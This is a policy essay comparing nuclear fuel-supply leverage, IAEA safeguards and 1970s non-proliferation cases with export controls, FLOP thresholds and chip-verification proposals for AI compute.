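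Such a rate quickly erodes a barrier based on compute. Suppose that training today's best model takes all the compute the leading country can devote to it, and a second country has only a twelfth as much. If the compute required halves every eight months, the second country could match that model in about 29 months without any new chips. Given the range in the estimated halving time, this could take 18 to 50 months. Centrifuges also enriched uranium far more efficiently than diffusion did, but their owners had to build new plants to benefit, while a developer can apply a better training method to chips it already owns.

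Distillation is a faster way to obtain the capability. A developer sends a large number of questions to a stronger model, collects the answers and trains its own model to produce similar ones. The developer can gain a good deal this way from expensive training it did not pay for. Buyers of nuclear fuel have no equivalent method, because they cannot learn to enrich uranium by examining the fuel.

To hinder distillation, AI companies can close suspicious accounts and limit what their models reveal. These defences seem to have some effect. The Business Times reports that the Chinese company Z.AI missed its planned November release of GLM-5.5 partly because of them, and that restrictions on computing could delay the model into 2027. But one company can't stop distillation alone. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation*, reports that Moonshot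 switched to these models after OpenAI and Anthropic shut it out. Buyers of nuclear technology also turned to other suppliers when one refused them, before exporters agreed on common terms. A lawsuit can't undo training that has already happened, although International Business Times' *China Turns To American AI To Train Its Own Models* (2026) notes that American officials think some forms of distillation may violate intellectual property law.

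Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model and use it without having to train one. *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma, 2026) reports that Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and published its weights eleven days later. Independent measures placed it within one generation of the leading American models.

Moonshot usually puts out a major release every six months, so a generation is about six months. The comparison leaves out models that companies have not released, and benchmark scores may not reflect how well a model does real work. Even if the true delay were a year, it would be far shorter than any of the nuclear routes, and every country would benefit at the same time.

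Running such a model takes relatively little hardware. Z.AI's GLM-5.4 is built on a model with 750 billion parameters. At one byte per parameter, a dozen or so H100s would have enough memory to run a copy. Serving a whole country would take many more H100s, which a supplier could still withhold.

### Using a model and building the next one

These routes differ in how much they help a country to train a better model than the one it can already use.

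| Route | Use of today's capability | Means to build the next model | What the supplier can do afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smuggled chips | Yes | Yes, limited by how many arrive | Very little |
| Rented chips | Yes | Yes, while access lasts | End access, but not recover finished models |
| Better algorithms | Yes, after a delay | Yes, but rivals can use them too | Keep its own new methods secret for a time |
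| Distillation | A near copy | Some, mostly up to the stronger model's level | Block further questions |
| Open weights | Yes, almost free | A starting point, but no compute | Nothing once others have downloaded the file |

An open-weight model can help its users build its successor by writing code and designing experiments. Rhodium Group notes that AI developers have used their own models this way for years, and that models able to build their successors without human help may be close. A country that downloaded a model with that ability would gain the equivalent of a very capable research staff, but it would still need compute to run many copies and test the ideas they produced.

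*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) argues that better algorithms let more developers reach any given capability, but also let the developers with the most compute go further. This is the main reply to the claim that better algorithms make control of compute useless. If one country has twelve times as much compute as another, and a new method doubles what each can do with it, the first still has twelve times as much effective compute. It reaches new capabilities first, and the other country gets them later.

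Some methods may even widen the gap between countries with many chips and countries with few. Gundlach and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, reproduced some past improvements in small experiments and found that they explained only a small part of the measured progress. Much of the rest came from methods whose advantage grows with compute. The most important was the transformer, the design behind almost all current language models. If this remains true, a country with few chips will gain less from new algorithms than the average rate suggests, and the estimate of 29 months in the earlier example will be too short.

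The reply's arithmetic is sound, but it assumes that more effective compute leads to a noticeably better model. Recent evidence casts doubt on this. American companies have far more compute than Chinese ones, yet Kimi K3 came within one generation of the leading American models, which suggests a gap of months, not two years or more. Distillation, smuggling and renting could explain most of why the gap is smaller than the difference in compute would predict. Developers also spread their compute over many projects and customers, so a smaller company that concentrates on one training run can come closer to the leaders than national totals imply.

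Grunewald estimates that smuggled and rented chips probably make up almost half of China's AI compute. Losing them would be a large shock, and some observers already expect the gap to grow. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, says the lag may be as long as nine months. A lag that long would support the view that a lead in compute can sustain a lead at the frontier, but it would also mean that the rest of the world gets each new capability within a year, as long as someone keeps publishing model weights.

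### Leverage over leaders and over everyone else

A government that wants its companies to train the world's best models needs very large quantities of compute, year after year. An open-weight model is a poor substitute because it only brings the government level with what others have already published. Smuggling chips, renting compute and distilling other models are better substitutes, and the United States has some power to restrict all three. If it succeeded, its chips would become more valuable to China, and it could ask for more in return. But such a government also highly values what it would have to give up, so the added leverage might still not be enough to win the concession.

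Most countries do not expect to lead in AI. They want models that work well for businesses, schools, hospitals and perhaps armed forces, and a model a few months behind the best is often good enough. A chip supplier can't credibly offer these countries access to an existing capability as a reward, because they can download a model that has it. The supplier can still influence them, because they need many chips to offer AI services to a whole population. It might get them to report where the chips are, stop reselling them or refuse certain customers.

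Suppliers of nuclear fuel had little leverage over governments determined to build a bomb and more over the many that mainly wanted electricity, which is roughly the opposite of the pattern for AI compute. A customer that gave up enrichment and reprocessing in exchange for fuel also gave up the means to make bomb material. A country that promises not to train large AI models, however, can still run models trained by others, so the promise would delay its access to a dangerous capability by months at most unless other developers also stopped publishing their weights.

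## Separating permitted from forbidden use, and checking it

A country may promise not to make bomb material, or not to train AI models above a certain size, and then secretly break that promise. A supplier's leverage therefore depends on how reliably inspectors can catch violations without accusing innocent buyers. The inspectors also need a clear line between permitted and forbidden use.

### How inspectors account for nuclear material

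IAEA inspectors work much like auditors. Governments report how much nuclear material they have and where it is, and the inspectors check these reports against what they find. They cannot trace every gram, so they look for losses big enough to matter. The IAEA defines a "significant quantity" as roughly the amount from which a state might be able to make one bomb, allowing for material lost in manufacturing. It is 8 kg of plutonium or, in highly enriched uranium, 25 kg of uranium-235. For low-enriched uranium, which a state would have to enrich further, it is 75 kg of uranium-235.

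These amounts may be too high. The Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, proposed cutting those for plutonium and highly enriched uranium to about an eighth, according to the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*. Inspectors would then have to detect the loss of 1 kg of plutonium.

Inspectors also have to notice forbidden use in time. The IAEA estimates that a well-prepared state could turn plutonium or highly enriched uranium metal into bomb parts in 7 to 10 days. Starting from spent fuel would take one to three months, and starting from low-enriched uranium would take three to twelve months. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) reports that inspectors typically come every one, three or twelve months, depending on the material.

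On each visit, inspectors count items, weigh containers, measure radiation and take samples. Seals and cameras save them from recounting material that nobody has touched. Inspectors check many containers roughly, in case someone has emptied one, and a random few precisely, in case someone has taken a little from each. For the most sensitive material, they aim for a 90% to 95% chance of detection.

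This system has worked well at declared facilities. Baker finds no case of a state trying to divert a significant quantity from a facility under the comprehensive safeguards that the NPT requires. The Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Energy Cooperation with Foreign Countries* finds that no country under such safeguards and "in good standing" with the IAEA has made weapons material in declared facilities. That wording leaves out any country that had lost its good standing.

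Comprehensive safeguards were weak at detecting secret facilities. Iraq, Iran, Libya and Syria all built such facilities while under these safeguards, and inspectors did not notice. Part of Iraq's programme operated in buildings next to ones that inspectors visited. After the 1991 Gulf War exposed the programme, the IAEA drew up the Additional Protocol, an extra agreement that lets inspectors visit almost any location, usually at 24 hours' notice, and swab surfaces for traces of uranium. Over half of the NPT's members without nuclear weapons have adopted it. Inspectors still depend mainly on tips from national intelligence agencies to know where to look. Baker knows of no state that has built a secret fuel-cycle facility while under the protocol, but considers the protocol nearly untested.

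### Tracking uranium by supplier

IAEA inspectors do not record which country supplied the material they check, so suppliers have to track their own material. Material that carries a supplier's conditions is called "obligated". GAO's *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2011) lists nine promises that American law normally requires from a customer. Several of them create consent rights, which require the customer to get American approval before it enriches or reprocesses the material, stores any plutonium or highly enriched uranium from it, or passes it to another country.

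The same conditions apply to plutonium that forms inside American fuel. Safeguards continue for as long as the customer has the material, even if the agreement ends. If a customer without nuclear weapons explodes a nuclear device or ends its IAEA safeguards, the United States may demand the material and equipment back.

The United States can enforce these rights only if it knows where its material is, and it often has not known. In 1992 Congress asked for the location of all the highly enriched uranium the country had exported. Officials could confirm the location of 1,160 kg of an estimated 17,500 kg, about 7%. They had only 90 days, and some governments did not reply in time, so the rest was not necessarily missing. But GAO found no sign that anyone had finished the count by 2011.

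At that time American agencies compared their records every year with only five partners. The agencies' report on Japan filled 69 pages, while their report on the whole European Atomic Energy Community filled one. Australia compares records with every customer each year and reports the results to its parliament. The American shortfall therefore seems to reflect reluctance to do the paperwork more than technical difficulty.

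Uranium atoms carry no mark of origin, so obligations can be tracked only in account books. GAO's *Nuclear Material* (2016) explains that uranium from an Australian mine can pick up more obligations as it passes through Canadian, European and Japanese plants. Two plants can also swap the obligations on equal amounts of uranium without moving any of it. U.S. plants did this 817 times between October 2003 and November 2015, mostly because power companies wanted fuel with particular obligations, or with none.

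### Fuel for a reactor and uranium for a bomb

Accounting for uranium shows how much a country has. To judge what its enrichment plants could do with it, inspectors also need to know how much separative work each task takes. The calculation gives every batch of uranium a value per kilogram that depends only on x, its share of uranium-235:

V(x) = (2x − 1) ln(x / (1 − x))

The value is zero for an even mixture of the two isotopes and rises as the mixture becomes purer in either one. A plant takes in F kilograms of feed and turns it into P kilograms of product and W kilograms of waste. The separative work is the value of what comes out minus the value of what went in:

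SWU = P·V(x_P) + W·V(x_W) − F·V(x_F)

No uranium-235 disappears in the process, so the amount of feed is F = P(x_P − x_W) / (x_F − x_W), and the amount of tails is W = F − P.

Suppose a plant makes 1 kg of reactor fuel from natural uranium. The uranium-235 content is 4.5% in the fuel, 0.711% in the natural uranium and 0.25% in the waste. The plant needs 4.25 / 0.461, or 9.22 kg, of feed and produces 8.22 kg of waste. In the formula for separative work, the values per kilogram are 2.78 for the product, 5.96 for the waste and 4.87 for the feed. Calculated from unrounded figures, the work required is 2.78 + 48.98 − 44.89, or about 6.9 SWU.

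The same formula gives about 208 SWU for 1 kg of 90% uranium. *No Rush to Enrich* (von Hippel and Weiner, 2019) rounds this to 200, which makes 5,000 SWU for the 25 kg commonly estimated for one bomb. But the IAEA's significant quantity is 25 kg of uranium-235 alone, which corresponds to 27.8 kg of 90% uranium and about 5,800 SWU.

*The Military Significance of Small Uranium Enrichment Facilities Fed with Low-Enrichment Uranium* (Gilinsky and Hoehn, 1969) estimated that enriching fuel for a large reactor takes about 130,000 separative work units (SWU) a year, close to the World Nuclear Association's present figure of 140,000. A plant with that capacity could instead make enough material for more than 20 bombs a year.

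Gilinsky and Hoehn worried mainly that a country could start from reactor fuel instead of natural uranium, because American policy at the time let customers stockpile five years' supply.

| Task | Starting material | Separative work |
|---|---|---|
| 1 kg of 4.5% fuel | 9.2 kg of natural uranium | 6.9 SWU |
| A year's fuel for a large reactor | About 180 tonnes of natural uranium | 130,000 to 140,000 SWU |
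| One significant quantity, as 90% uranium | 5.4 tonnes of natural uranium | 5,800 SWU |
| The same, from 4% reactor fuel, leaving 2% in the waste | 1.2 tonnes of fuel | About 940 SWU |

A supplier that withholds fuel can eventually shut down a country's nuclear power stations, but it cannot stop a bomb programme that has its own enrichment plant, even if the plant has less than a hundredth of the capacity needed to fuel a large reactor. Suppliers therefore had to use their leverage over electricity to obtain promises about bombs.

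The fuel trade gave suppliers some evidence of how customers were using their fuel. Plutonium that stays in a reactor for the normal time is awkward to use in weapons, and Gilinsky and Hoehn calculated that a country wanting purer plutonium would have to replace its fuel about six times as often. They noted that the American monopoly on enrichment provided a "gross check" on such misuse, because the country would have to order the extra fuel from the United States.

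With AI, the feared activity may need a large share of the chip supply. Training a leading model takes tens of thousands of chips for months, so withholding chips can directly prevent or delay it. A supplier has much less direct control over the misuse of an existing model, because misuse needs far fewer chips.

### Where the line would be for AI

Governments have so far set thresholds for AI based on the number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, used to train a model. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if it was trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, and gives its developer extra duties, such as testing the model and reporting serious incidents. In October 2023 President Biden ordered developers to report models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but California used the same threshold in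 a law later that year. None of these measures forbids training above its threshold.

A common rule of thumb is that training takes six floating-point operations (FLOP) per parameter for each token, or small piece of text, that the model processes. A model with 400 billion parameters that trains on 15 trillion tokens therefore needs about 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP, which falls between the two thresholds.

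An H100 can perform about 10^15 operations a second at most and perhaps 40% of that in practice. Reaching 10^26 FLOP in 100 days would therefore take about 29,000 H100s. The American rule on remote access allows about 760 H100s without a licence. Those would take roughly a year to reach 10^25 FLOP and ten years to reach 10^26.

A fixed threshold becomes outdated as training methods improve. If the compute needed for a given performance keeps halving every eight months, a model that takes 10^26 FLOP to train today will take 10^25 in about 27 months. Increasingly capable models would then fall below the threshold. Lowering it would keep them covered, but would also cover more developers with ordinary aims. A count of training compute can also miss much of what makes a model capable, such as training on a stronger model's answers or using more compute to answer each question after training.

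Baker suggests adjusting any such threshold so that it keeps covering high-risk development. That makes technical sense, but it weakens the supplier's promise. A buyer that agrees to stay below 10^26 FLOP may suspect that the supplier will demand 10^25 next, which is one of the fears Pauly found in targets of coercion.

The 20% enrichment threshold has lasted because it rests on physics. Krass (1983), in *Uranium Enrichment and Nuclear Weapon Proliferation*, explains that uranium metal enriched to less than 10% cannot explode in any amount. Above 10%, the amount needed for an explosion falls rapidly as enrichment rises. The IAEA used judgement in choosing exactly 20%, but better engineering cannot make fuel enriched to 4% explode.

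It is also impossible to tell what a computation is for by counting its operations. A chip multiplies matrices in the same way whether the model is translating a contract or designing a weapon. Training a model looks somewhat different from running one, because training usually keeps thousands of chips in constant contact, while separate groups of chips can each run their own copy of a model. But developers now train models partly by having them attempt huge numbers of tasks and reinforcing what works, so much of a training run consists of running the model.

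### How sharp the nuclear line was

Histories of the safeguards negotiations, which Baker draws on, suggest a less clear line between civil and military nuclear technology than Klyman and Piliero see. Governments bargained over where in the fuel cycle inspections should start, and the main uranium producers opposed inspections of mines and ore processing. Gilinsky and Hoehn quote an Italian official who in 1968 wanted to exempt reactor fuel from all controls, arguing that it was "of no use at all" for bombs.

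Some of these lines are still disputed. The United States makes tritium, a gas that boosts its nuclear weapons, in a Tennessee reactor that also supplies public electricity. The US government says it may not fuel this reactor with foreign-obligated uranium. Urenco, which enriches uranium in New Mexico under such an obligation, sees no objection. As von Hippel and Weiner point out, the treaty restricts material such as enriched uranium and plutonium but does not mention tritium. Two identical batches of fuel can have different permitted uses solely because of entries in an account book, and companies can swap those entries.

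The nuclear regime thus functioned with limits that governments had to negotiate, so the lack of a natural line between permitted and forbidden uses of AI does not rule out an agreement. But nuclear negotiators could base their rules on enrichment, a measure whose meaning does not change and which inspectors can take from a small sample. A count of the operations used to train a model becomes less informative each year, and inspectors cannot determine it from the finished model nearly as precisely.

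### Checks proposed for chips

A registry that tracks chips by serial number would need owners to report each chip's location and every sale or move. Baker argues that detailed reports help even when they are false, because they give inspectors more to check. Inspectors may need only one visit to disprove a declaration that gives a number for each building, but they may have to visit most of a country's data centres to disprove a national total.

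Location verification would check the registry remotely. A server in a known place sends a coded request to a chip, which signs its reply with a secret key. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the reply arrives 10 milliseconds after the request was sent, the chip is at most 1,000 kilometres of cable away. The owner can delay the reply but cannot make it arrive sooner. A smuggler could still cheat by extracting the key and putting it in another device near the server. The check also does not show who is renting the chip or what it is being used for.

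Inspectors would need records of the chips' work to learn what the chips are doing. Baker gives the example of a tamper-evident log built into the chip. Yonadav Shavit, whose research Baker builds on, proposed that chips occasionally save a fingerprint of the model weights they are working on. Developers would keep a record of each training run, and inspectors would check that the record accounts for the fingerprints on a sample of chips.

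If such records were reliable, inspectors would need to examine only a small sample of chips. Suppose a country declares a million H100s and secretly uses 29,000 of them for a 10^26 FLOP training run. A random sample of about 100 chips would have a 95% chance of including at least one from the run, the detection rate the IAEA aims for with its most sensitive material.

This calculation works only for registered chips. Epoch AI's median estimate for chips smuggled into China, 660,000 H100-equivalents, is more than 20 times what the secret run would need. Hidden chips would be like Iraq's hidden facilities, but they leave no uranium particles for inspectors to find. Intelligence agencies might notice a building that draws the roughly 40 megawatts needed for such a run, but from outside it would look like any other data centre.

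By late 2026 location checks had made the most progress. Reuters reported in December 2025 that Nvidia had built optional software that estimates a chip's location from how quickly it communicates with Nvidia's servers. The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in Congress in May 2025, would require some kind of location check on exported chips. The Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Congressman Bill Foster, who co-sponsored the bill, recalled that Nvidia's staff told him privately "of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

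In mid-November Congress was still considering adding the bill to its annual defence legislation. The version a House committee passed in March would give the Commerce Department up to a year to require a security mechanism, which could be location signals or just periodic inspections. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026), who has no legal training, objects that "periodic" need not mean random, so an owner might move chips before the inspectors arrive. The IAEA uses random and short-notice visits for this reason.

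Even a strict version of the bill would check only whether chips had gone to a forbidden place. That would help the United States deny chips to China. The United States would also need the workload records if it wanted to sell chips on condition that the buyer trains nothing above an agreed size, and those records are much further from being ready to use.

### What nuclear verification teaches

Baker, who did most of the research as a contractor for OpenAI's policy team, concludes that checking large-scale AI training need not be harder than problems nuclear inspectors have already solved. For this to hold, engineers must first develop affordable ways to verify what chips have done without exposing secrets, and governments must set up a limited inspection system they can expand later.

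The nuclear record gives good reason to think governments can accept intrusive checks. The United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear missiles were based. Under a later treaty, American and Russian inspectors counted the warheads on each other's missiles through soft covers that hid the design. Baker's rough calculations suggest that inspecting large data centres would cost about as much as nuclear inspections or less. The IAEA's verification budget for 2022 was about $150 million, which is small compared with the price of one large AI data centre.

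The strongest nuclear verification systems grew out of weaker ones. IAEA safeguards at first covered only research reactors, and in the 1960s many governments would have rejected the surprise visits that inspectors now make. Baker therefore recommends starting with an incomplete system, provided its rules make it easy to strengthen.

Baker deliberately leaves aside whether governments would agree to any of this. The IAEA has done most of its work in countries without nuclear weapons. According to Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*, it checks only selected facilities in the five NPT members that have them, and the government can withdraw material from inspection. An agreement to limit the most advanced AI would have to cover the countries with the most compute. The treaties under which the United States and the Soviet Union inspected each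 other are a closer precedent than the NPT, but neither country relied on the other to supply its missiles.

AI inspectors would also have less room for error. The world learned of Iraq's secret programme before it had produced a bomb, and the IAEA then had time to strengthen its rules. A government that diverts uranium can be made to hand it back, and inspectors can weigh what it returns, but once a training run ends, a government can copy the model weights and hide them. A run may last only 100 days, so inspectors who came once a year, as they do for some nuclear material, could miss all of it.

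## What nuclear suppliers obtained by offering and withholding fuel

After India tested a nuclear device in May 1974, the United States tried to keep enrichment and reprocessing plants out of countries that did not yet have them. It still enriched most of the reactor fuel used outside the communist world. It also sold reactors, lent buyers the money for them and defended some of the countries it was trying to influence. It stopped some sales of enrichment and reprocessing plants and obtained stricter safeguards on others. But offering or withholding fuel seldom changed a government's mind, and India found other suppliers after it lost its American fuel.

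### Five cases from the 1970s

| Buyer | American demand | Offer or threat | Buyer's alternatives | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea, 1974–1976 | Cancel a French reprocessing plant | Loss of troops, nuclear cooperation and loans | Nothing that could replace American protection | South Korea cancelled the plant |
| Brazil, 1975–1977 | West Germany should not sell it enrichment and reprocessing plants | Diplomatic pressure, mostly on West Germany | German technology, later its own | The sale went ahead with stricter safeguards |
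| Iran under the Shah, 1974–1978 | No reprocessing of American fuel without consent | Reactors and fuel | French and West German reactors | Iran agreed, but the revolution came before anyone signed |
| Pakistan, 1972–1980 | Give up a French reprocessing plant, later enrichment | Combat aircraft; loss of aid | Its own centrifuges, built from copied designs | France cancelled the plant; Pakistan enriched uranium anyway |
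| India, from 1978 | Accept safeguards on all nuclear facilities | End of fuel for the Tarapur reactors | Fuel from France, later China and Russia | India refused and kept the reactors running |

South Korea's president, Park Chung-hee, decided in December 1974 to develop nuclear weapons in secret. The United States had announced in 1970 that it would cut its forces there from 63,000 to 42,000, and Park doubted that the rest would stay. His government then negotiated with France for a pilot reprocessing plant. Cleary (2012), in *Persuading Countries to Forgo Nuclear Fuel-Making*, recounts that American officials threatened to withdraw their troops and their help with South Korea's civil nuclear programme. In August 1975 the defence secretary, James Schlesinger, warned Park that a South Korean bomb would give the Soviet Union a justification for threatening South Korea with nuclear weapons.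 South Korea gave up the plant that winter.

Fuel can explain little of this success. South Korea's first power reactor did not start until 1977, so a fuel embargo in 1975 would not have shut anything down. Losing finance was a more immediate threat, because South Korea wanted an American government loan for its second reactor. Canada, which was selling it a heavy-water reactor, also pressed it to drop the French plant. The threat to remove American troops was probably the most serious, since South Korea would not have been able to deter North Korea on its own for some time. The United States was also South Korea's largest trading partner.

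Cleary calls South Korea the most successful of his cases but doubts that other negotiations could repeat it. The United States had strong influence over South Korea through an alliance formed in war, and its other aims in the region supported the same policy. Even there, its attention lapsed when the Carter administration let South Korea acquire a laboratory for examining used fuel, objecting only to its size, although technicians could practise an important part of reprocessing there.

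When West Germany agreed to sell nuclear technology to Brazil, American officials put most of their pressure on West Germany. Brazil's military government wanted to catch up with Argentina's nuclear programme, and West Germany wanted work for its reactor industry during a recession. President Gerald Ford and his secretary of state, Henry Kissinger, disliked the sale but did not raise it in three meetings with the West German chancellor in 1975. That June, Kissinger told the West German foreign minister that Washington was satisfied with the safeguards. President Jimmy Carter tried harder to stop the sale and sent his vice-president to Bonn, but West Germany confirmed in April 1977 that it would go ahead.

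The United States could also threaten Brazil's own fuel supply. But the German enrichment plant was supposed to be ready in time to fuel Brazil's reactors, so the threat gave Brazil another reason to want the plant. American officials did obtain unusually broad safeguards covering any facility Brazil built with the same process over the next twenty years. The German enrichment method then performed badly, and rising costs delayed the reprocessing plant indefinitely. Meanwhile, Brazil learned to enrich uranium by itself in a secret programme.

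The Shah of Iran planned 20,000 megawatts of nuclear power, with six to eight of the reactors expected to come from the United States. The Ford administration wanted the sales and proposed that Iran reprocess American fuel in a plant shared with other countries. Iranian officials resented the idea and thought it unworkable in the Middle East. Kissinger privately called it a "fraud", because Iran could expel the foreign partners and keep the plant. Iran also refused a 1976 American offer to buy back the used fuel and supply fresh fuel.

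Carter then insisted on an American veto over reprocessing, and in August 1978 Iran's negotiators initialled an agreement that ruled out reprocessing American fuel in Iran. The United States had obtained more with this tougher demand than with its earlier, more flexible one, although the Iranian revolution came before the promise could be tested. American scientists had already noticed that a research centre planned at Isfahan was unusually large and, in theory, big enough to produce plutonium for weapons.

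Pakistan's only power reactor was a Canadian model that ran on natural uranium, so the United States had no enriched fuel to withhold from it. Canada stopped supplying fuel and spare parts at the end of 1976, but Pakistan was making its own fuel by about 1980. The United States offered weapons and aid instead. In August 1976 the Ford administration offered 100 A-7 attack aircraft if Pakistan gave up the French reprocessing plant. Pakistan's prime minister, Zulfikar Ali Bhutto, had started the nuclear weapons programme after the country lost a war to India, and the United States would not give him the security guarantee he had asked for.

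Kissinger thought the threat to stop arms sales had little effect partly because few American weapons were reaching Pakistan anyway. In 1977 officials drew up a larger offer of arms, economic aid and financing for a French reactor. Carter approved only some less advanced aircraft and questioned the reactor financing. His administration cut development aid that September.

In 1978 France cancelled the reprocessing plant it was supplying to Pakistan, partly under American pressure. American intelligence agencies, which had underestimated Pakistan's centrifuge programme, thought its chances of making a bomb had fallen sharply. The United States cut aid to Pakistan again in 1979 under a law against unsupervised enrichment. But after the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan that December, the United States needed Pakistan's help, which gave Pakistan the greater leverage of the two. The United States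 offered $400 million over two years, about half of it military aid. Pakistan turned this down as too little, and the Reagan administration later gave it more.

### Tarapur and the 1978 Act

The Tarapur power station near Bombay was a better test of fuel as a source of leverage, because India was not an American ally and Washington could not threaten to withdraw American protection. General Electric had built the station's two reactors, which needed enriched uranium, and in 1963 the United States had agreed to supply the fuel for thirty years.

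The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act of 1978 required states without recognised nuclear weapons to accept safeguards at all their nuclear facilities, including those they had built themselves, in order to receive US nuclear exports. Existing customers had about two years to comply. India allowed inspectors into Tarapur but not into the facilities that had made plutonium for its 1974 test, and refused to change this. It argued that the United States could not add a condition to a contract fifteen years after signing it.

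The United States hesitated to carry out its threat against India. In 1980 President Carter approved another 38 tons of fuel over the objections of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The House of Representatives voted to stop the shipment, but the Senate allowed it by 48 votes to 46. In 1982 President Reagan and Prime Minister Indira Gandhi agreed that France would take over the supply. The United States thus complied with its own law, but the French supply it helped arrange made that law ineffective against India.

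France stopped supplying fuel to Tarapur in 1993, after adopting the US condition that buyers accept safeguards on all their nuclear facilities. China then supplied the fuel, and Russia followed in 2001, claiming that the reactors needed it for safety reasons. Most other members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group objected. India never accepted the condition, but it did keep Tarapur under inspection. Fuel supply may have helped keep India to its promises about these two reactors, even though it did not secure the wider promise that Congress wanted.

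In 2008 the suppliers' group exempted India from the rule at the United States' request. The Bush administration had argued that cooperation would lead to sales of American reactors. According to the Arms Control Association's *The U.S.-Saudi Agreement for Civil Nuclear Cooperation* (2026), no American company has sold India a reactor since.

Other buyers could see that an American contract did not guarantee American fuel. The United States had already stopped taking new enrichment orders in 1974, and Brazil signed a nuclear deal with West Germany the next year. The Central Intelligence Agency later concluded that Brazil chose West Germany mainly because it was willing to provide an enrichment plant. In 1983 Argentina revealed that it had secretly built its own enrichment plant, which its officials said was a response to the United States' refusal to fuel their research reactors.

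Governments that want enrichment for other reasons can find it convenient to cite unreliable suppliers. Brazil's generals also valued prestige and independence, and they were competing with Argentina. But an unreliable supplier does make a costly enrichment plant easier to justify, both abroad and to the officials at home who must pay for it. A supplier that cuts off one customer can therefore make it harder to persuade the next to forgo enrichment, even if the first has to give in.

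### Why scholars count these cases differently

Cleary thinks the United States had considerable power in the 1970s but often chose not to use it. It would not endanger its alliance with West Germany or its influence over Iran for the sake of non-proliferation. He also argues that measures aimed at suppliers mostly gain time, because a government's decision about making fuel depends more on its security, economy and politics. These two conclusions are somewhat in tension, because greater pressure might have changed little if those factors dominate. Cleary admits that he cannot be sure greater pressure would have worked.

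The political scientist Miller, in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (2017), judges the same period more favourably. He considers American efforts in Brazil, Iran, Pakistan, South Korea and Taiwan partly or entirely successful because they prevented exports or tightened safeguards. Cleary focuses more on whether the buyers gave up making fuel. In Pakistan, the French sale was stopped but a bomb was not prevented, so whether the American effort succeeded depends on which of these was the aim.

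The United States could no longer apply the same pressure. Declassified documents show that US officials dealing with Brazil, South Korea and Pakistan could bargain with reactor technology, finance and fuel. The country has since lost much of its position as a supplier of all three, including nearly all its share of world enrichment. It still has allies that rely on it for defence, and that reliance was the most important source of pressure on South Korea. Miller adds that the United States remains very influential in the Nuclear Suppliers Group, so it can apply pressure through other countries' exports as well as its own.

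### What the statistics show

Individual cases overrepresent governments that wanted a bomb or a sensitive nuclear plant, because those were the ones Washington confronted. To test whether civil nuclear power restrains a wider range of countries, Miller compared how often countries with and without it began seeking nuclear weapons from 1954 to 2000. He counted each country once per year, excluding years when it was already seeking them.

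| Measure | With nuclear power | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Began a weapons programme in a given year, counting only reactors in operation | 0.17% | 0.25% |
| The same, also counting reactors under construction | 0.51% | 0.20% |
| Obtained a weapon after starting a programme, 1954 to 2017 | 4 of 9 | 3 of 8 |

The first two rows show differences in opposite directions, and neither is statistically significant at the 5% level. The counts are also very small. The 0.17% is a single case, Argentina, out of 592 country-years with a working power reactor, and historians dispute whether Argentina ever wanted a bomb.

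Countries with nuclear power also tend to be richer and more industrial, so most of Miller's nine statistical models adjusted for such differences. In seven of the nine, the estimated effect of nuclear power was to reduce the chance of a weapons programme, but none of the nine effects was clearly different from zero. In the model least favourable to nuclear power among those that adjusted for wealth and industry, countries with nuclear power had 1.4 times the odds of starting a weapons programme in a given year. Having a substantial industrial base multiplied the odds by 7.24. Miller acknowledges that a real effect is hard to detect with so few cases, so his results are stronger evidence that nuclear power does not greatly increase the risk of a weapons programme than that it reduces the risk.

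Nicholas Miller proposes two reasons why nuclear power might discourage governments from building nuclear weapons, even though it gives them useful skills for doing so. First, buying reactors attracts inspectors and foreign spies, who may then discover a weapons programme. Second, nuclear power makes sanctions more damaging, because most power reactors depend on a few foreign suppliers. In 2017, 31 countries had working nuclear power programmes, but only 12 made fuel rods for the most common type of reactor, and 11 of those 12 belonged to the Nuclear Suppliers Group.

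More worryingly, Matthew Fuhrmann found in *Atomic Assistance* (2012) that countries with more agreements for peaceful nuclear cooperation were more likely to seek nuclear weapons, and that this held for nuclear power agreements in particular. Cooperation trains scientists and provides equipment, which makes a weapons programme easier to start.

Fuhrmann and Miller disagree partly because Fuhrmann counts agreements, many of which concern research or training, while Miller counts power reactors that a country is building or running. Miller points out that more than twenty countries in Fuhrmann's data signed nuclear power agreements but never began building a power reactor. Those countries could gain knowledge without coming to depend on foreign fuel.

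Both findings could be correct, because in the leverage model knowledge gives the buyer a better alternative to the supplier, while a working reactor makes the supplier's fuel more valuable to the buyer. A supplier would have the least leverage over a country that had received training but no power stations. Neither study tests this directly, and governments that choose imported reactors may already have been less interested in weapons.

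Miller argued in *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2014) that the best-known cases make sanctions look weaker than they are. Since the late 1970s, American sanctions have failed to stop weapons programmes that were already under way. But the threat of sanctions has discouraged countries that depend on the United States from starting programmes, so the governments that went ahead were mostly those with little to lose from sanctions. This would explain why threats so often fail in the cases that historians study. The explanation is hard to verify, because a deterred government may leave no record that it considered a programme.

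### Guaranteed fuel

Suppliers have also tried to remove a customer's reason for enriching uranium by guaranteeing its fuel supply. When Cleary surveyed such proposals in 2012, no shared fuel plant or fuel bank of the kind Eisenhower and later Obama proposed was operating yet. He thought this was mainly because most countries could already buy all the fuel they needed.

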